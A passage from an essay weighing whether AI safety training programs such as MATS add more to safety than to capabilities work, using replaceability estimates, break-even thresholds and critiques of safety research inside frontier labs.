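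More people want to do safety work than there are places for them. *There should be more AI safety orgs* says that even the training programs have to reject "a lot of great people". According to Kidd, many of the applicants MATS rejected were very proficient researchers or engineers, and some had already done safety research. He later wrote that applications from would-be scholars were growing by 80% a year, while the number of researchers MATS sent into the field grew by 25%. After three years at those rates, applications would have grown almost sixfold, while the number of researchers entering the field would have only roughly doubled.

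Defenders can reply that the queue is long only for beginners. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found plenty of talented junior researchers but a shortage of senior people to supervise them. A senior researcher can mentor only so many juniors before the quality of their work falls, so even well-funded organizations hire very selectively. They prefer people who need little supervision and have worked with a trusted colleague. A junior researcher who is hired probably displaces another junior, but a senior researcher who can supervise others allows organizations to hire more people.

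The interviews are useful but not conclusive. MATS Research describes the results as impressions rather than a quantitative study, and it trains people for these jobs, so it has a stake in how funders see the shortage. Some larger organizations told the interviewer that they could have taken on more people but lacked permission to add staff. Replaceability is strongest when the number of jobs is fixed in this way. Frontier companies often choose existing engineering staff to build safety measures into products, so outside candidates have less chance of getting those jobs.

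Falling acceptance rates for mentors at MATS are also some evidence against a shortage of supervisors. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, the program accepted every prospective mentor in the summer of 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. Those rejected may not have been good enough, but if many were, part of the limit is how many mentors the program can take.

Some trainees create jobs instead of competing for them. Marius Hobbhahn, who founded the evaluation group Apollo Research, said that the group "definitely wouldn't exist without MATS". Suppose 80 graduates go into safety. Seventy-eight take ordinary jobs and each add 0.2 of a person to the field after displacement, for a total of 15.6. The other two start organizations that each employ 15 people who would otherwise not have worked on safety. Counting the founders, the total is 47.6, so the average graduate adds about 0.6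 of a person instead of 0.2.

Safety jobs may also depend more on motivation. A lab can tell fairly quickly whether an engineer has made a model faster, even if she has no interest in where AI is heading. Safety research rarely gives such clear results, so someone who cares about the problem may choose a hard and important question, while an indifferent replacement would choose one that is easy to publish. A critic of Kidd's founders post made the related argument that the market doesn't correct safety organizations when they go wrong, so they depend more on the judgment of the people who run them.

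MATS partly selects for motivation through low pay. Kidd argues that willingness to give up salary is a "costly signal" that someone shares the program's aims. MATS cut its stipend from $40 an hour to $30 because 85% of the alumni it surveyed said they would accept the lower rate. If all of them would have accepted $40, the 25% cut would have put off 15% of them, implying a supply elasticity of about 0.6. With a fixed stipend budget, a 1% cut in the rate funds about 1% more places, so the demand elasticity is about 1. The net addition share is then 1/(1 + 0.6), or about 0.6. This is a rough figure from a survey about a short fellowship, but it fits the idea that people who care about the work are less likely to leave when pay falls.

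The reply from motivation is weaker if programs now select mostly for technical skill. The critic claimed that by the end of a MATS program, half the participants couldn't really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd believed this was wrong, and said that measures of scholars' technical ability had consistently risen. But he agreed that more and more mentors cared mainly about skill in carrying out research, generally in machine learning, and he thought this was good. Scholars with this skill may do better safety research, but they are also more useful to a lab's capabilities teams.

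### Putting the factors together

The number of graduates on each side, their net addition shares and the break-even ratio fit into one calculation. Suppose a program sends 80 graduates into safety and 10 into capabilities, the 8 to 1 split that MATS reported in 2026. If a_s and a_c are the net addition shares in the two fields, the program does more good than harm when

$$B > \frac{10\,a_c}{80\,a_s}.$$

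| Assumptions | B must be above |
|---|---|
| Equal net addition shares | 0.125 |
| Labs replace people easily, safety groups don't (a_c = 0.2, a_s = 0.8) | About 0.03 |
| Safety groups replace people easily, labs don't (a_c = 0.8, a_s = 0.2) | 0.5 |
| Equal shares, with one of the ten worth 100 median researchers | About 1.4 |
| Safety groups replace people easily, labs don't, and one of the ten is worth 100 | About 5.5 |

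With equal shares, replaceability cancels out and only the 8 to 1 split matters. So the symmetry objection removes the advantage defenders hoped to gain from replaceability, but it doesn't make the program harmful. Even if safety researchers are easier to replace, the program would be a mistake only if a capabilities researcher did at least twice as much harm as a safety researcher does good.

One exceptional person changes the result more. If one of the ten is worth 100 median researchers, the group is worth 109, and the program needs a B of about 1.4. That assumes none of the 80 safety graduates is exceptional. If one in ten of them is also worth 100, the safety group is worth 872 and the threshold falls back to 0.125. Exceptional people raise the threshold only if they are more likely than other graduates to choose capabilities work.

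In the last case in the table, a B of 10 is enough to justify the program but a B of 5 isn't, so Kidd's two figures from 2023 give opposite answers.

The calculation treats the program as equally responsible for both groups. Suppose nine tenths of the safety graduates would have done the same work without it, but only half of the capabilities graduates would have. If equal numbers of graduates enter each field, the program adds one person to safety for every five it adds to capabilities, and B must be above 5.

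In a crowded field, a training program can also send people who never attended it into capabilities work, because its graduates displace them from safety jobs. If a_s is 0.2, the 80 safety graduates displace 64 others. If one in ten of those goes into capabilities work instead, that adds 6.4 people to the capabilities labor pool. With a_c also at 0.2, the threshold rises slightly, from 0.125 to about 0.2.

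These thresholds are low compared with the published estimates of B, so to show that a program with an 8 to 1 split does harm, a critic usually has to argue that B is much lower than Kidd thinks, or that many of the 80 don't belong on the safety side.

### When safety work counts as harm

Some critics make both arguments about people who do safety work inside frontier labs. Ellen (2024), in *Why I think it’s net harmful to do technical safety research at AGI labs*, doubts that safety researchers can ever catch up, because they are looking for general ways to contain AI systems while other engineers keep making those systems more complex and connecting them to more of the outside world. If he is right, the benefit of each added safety researcher is close to zero.

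Ellen also thinks lab safety work does harm. Techniques for inspecting and steering a model help turn it into a product, and research on dangerous capabilities can give colleagues ideas for building them. Competition can lead managers to move safety researchers onto work they never agreed to do, and they may have to do it or lose their jobs. A visible safety effort also makes a lab look responsible, which helps it recruit idealistic capabilities researchers, lobby politicians and win customers.

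The overlap between safety techniques and products has the best support, and RLHF is the clearest example. Ellen's evidence on recruitment is weaker, mostly mock slogans about how labs present themselves. Someone could test the recruitment claim by asking capabilities staff why they chose their employer and whether they would have joined without its safety team.

The critic of Kidd's founders post goes further and argues that safety researchers at frontier labs have set the field back, because their presence has pressured many people to understate the danger. As evidence that their technical work has achieved little, he says that the Chinese model Kimi K2 is about as aligned as Anthropic's models. Even if he is right, the comparison doesn't show what would have happened without Anthropic's safety work, because Kimi's developers could have learned from Anthropic's published research. Kidd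 replied that he didn't think the work had zero value and that he would like to see more people working on safety at both companies.

80,000 Hours replied to Ellen's post in a comment signed Benjamin. It disagreed that technical safety research at labs does net harm, and said that even a non-safety job at a lab could be the best career step for some readers. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours had argued that a careful leading lab could use early AI systems to do safety research, test its models for danger and warn others of what it found. It hoped that good employees could become part of a lab's "conscience", and noted that they could also complain, blow the whistle or resign. But it warned that few people would influence specific decisions unless they became very senior, and that working at a lab could change someone's views without giving them any argument they would now accept.

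Ellen objected that many people who use the 80,000 Hours job board never read these warnings, because they can go straight from a listing to the lab's application page. After he complained privately about several listings, 80,000 Hours removed one, a software engineering job that seemed more focused on capabilities than it had at first. In 2023, 80,000 Hours found the three leading labs "reasonably inclined towards safety" but wasn't sure they could balance success and caution, while Ellen thought commercial pressure had already changed them.

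Another commenter gave Ellen the standard replaceability defense. If a safety-minded person turns down a lab's safety job, someone less skilled and less motivated will take it, and the lab will still use its safety team for publicity. The commenter thought it was probably good for safety-minded people to take even capabilities jobs, because a replacement would do the work "just about as well" but without the concern about safety. So he expected a noticeably worse replacement in the safety job but not in the capabilities job. Defenders need this difference to hold, but he gave no evidence for it.

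Ellen argued in reply to a similar question that people shouldn't treat taking a lab job as a purely individual choice. One engineer who refuses a job may change nothing, but if 80,000 Hours and similar organizations stopped recommending labs and explained why, a whole community might start to see the work as harmful and try to restrict it. He would rather less talented people took the jobs. His argument is strongest if safety-minded recruits are hard to replace, or if losing their approval would damage the labs' reputations.

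The effect on the earlier calculation depends on how many graduates work in lab safety. Kidd estimates that 22% of MATS alumni do safety work at for-profit companies. Some of these companies aren't frontier labs, but suppose 22 of the 80 safety graduates work at labs and each does as much harm as a capabilities researcher. The split becomes 58 to 32, and with equal net addition shares, B must be above 0.55. If each lab safety researcher instead does ten times as much harm as a capabilities researcher, because their work makes all of the company's models easier to sell, the threshold rises to about 4. The program would still do slightly more good than harm at Kidd's lower estimate of 5, if the 58 safety researchers outside the labs are as useful as he assumed.
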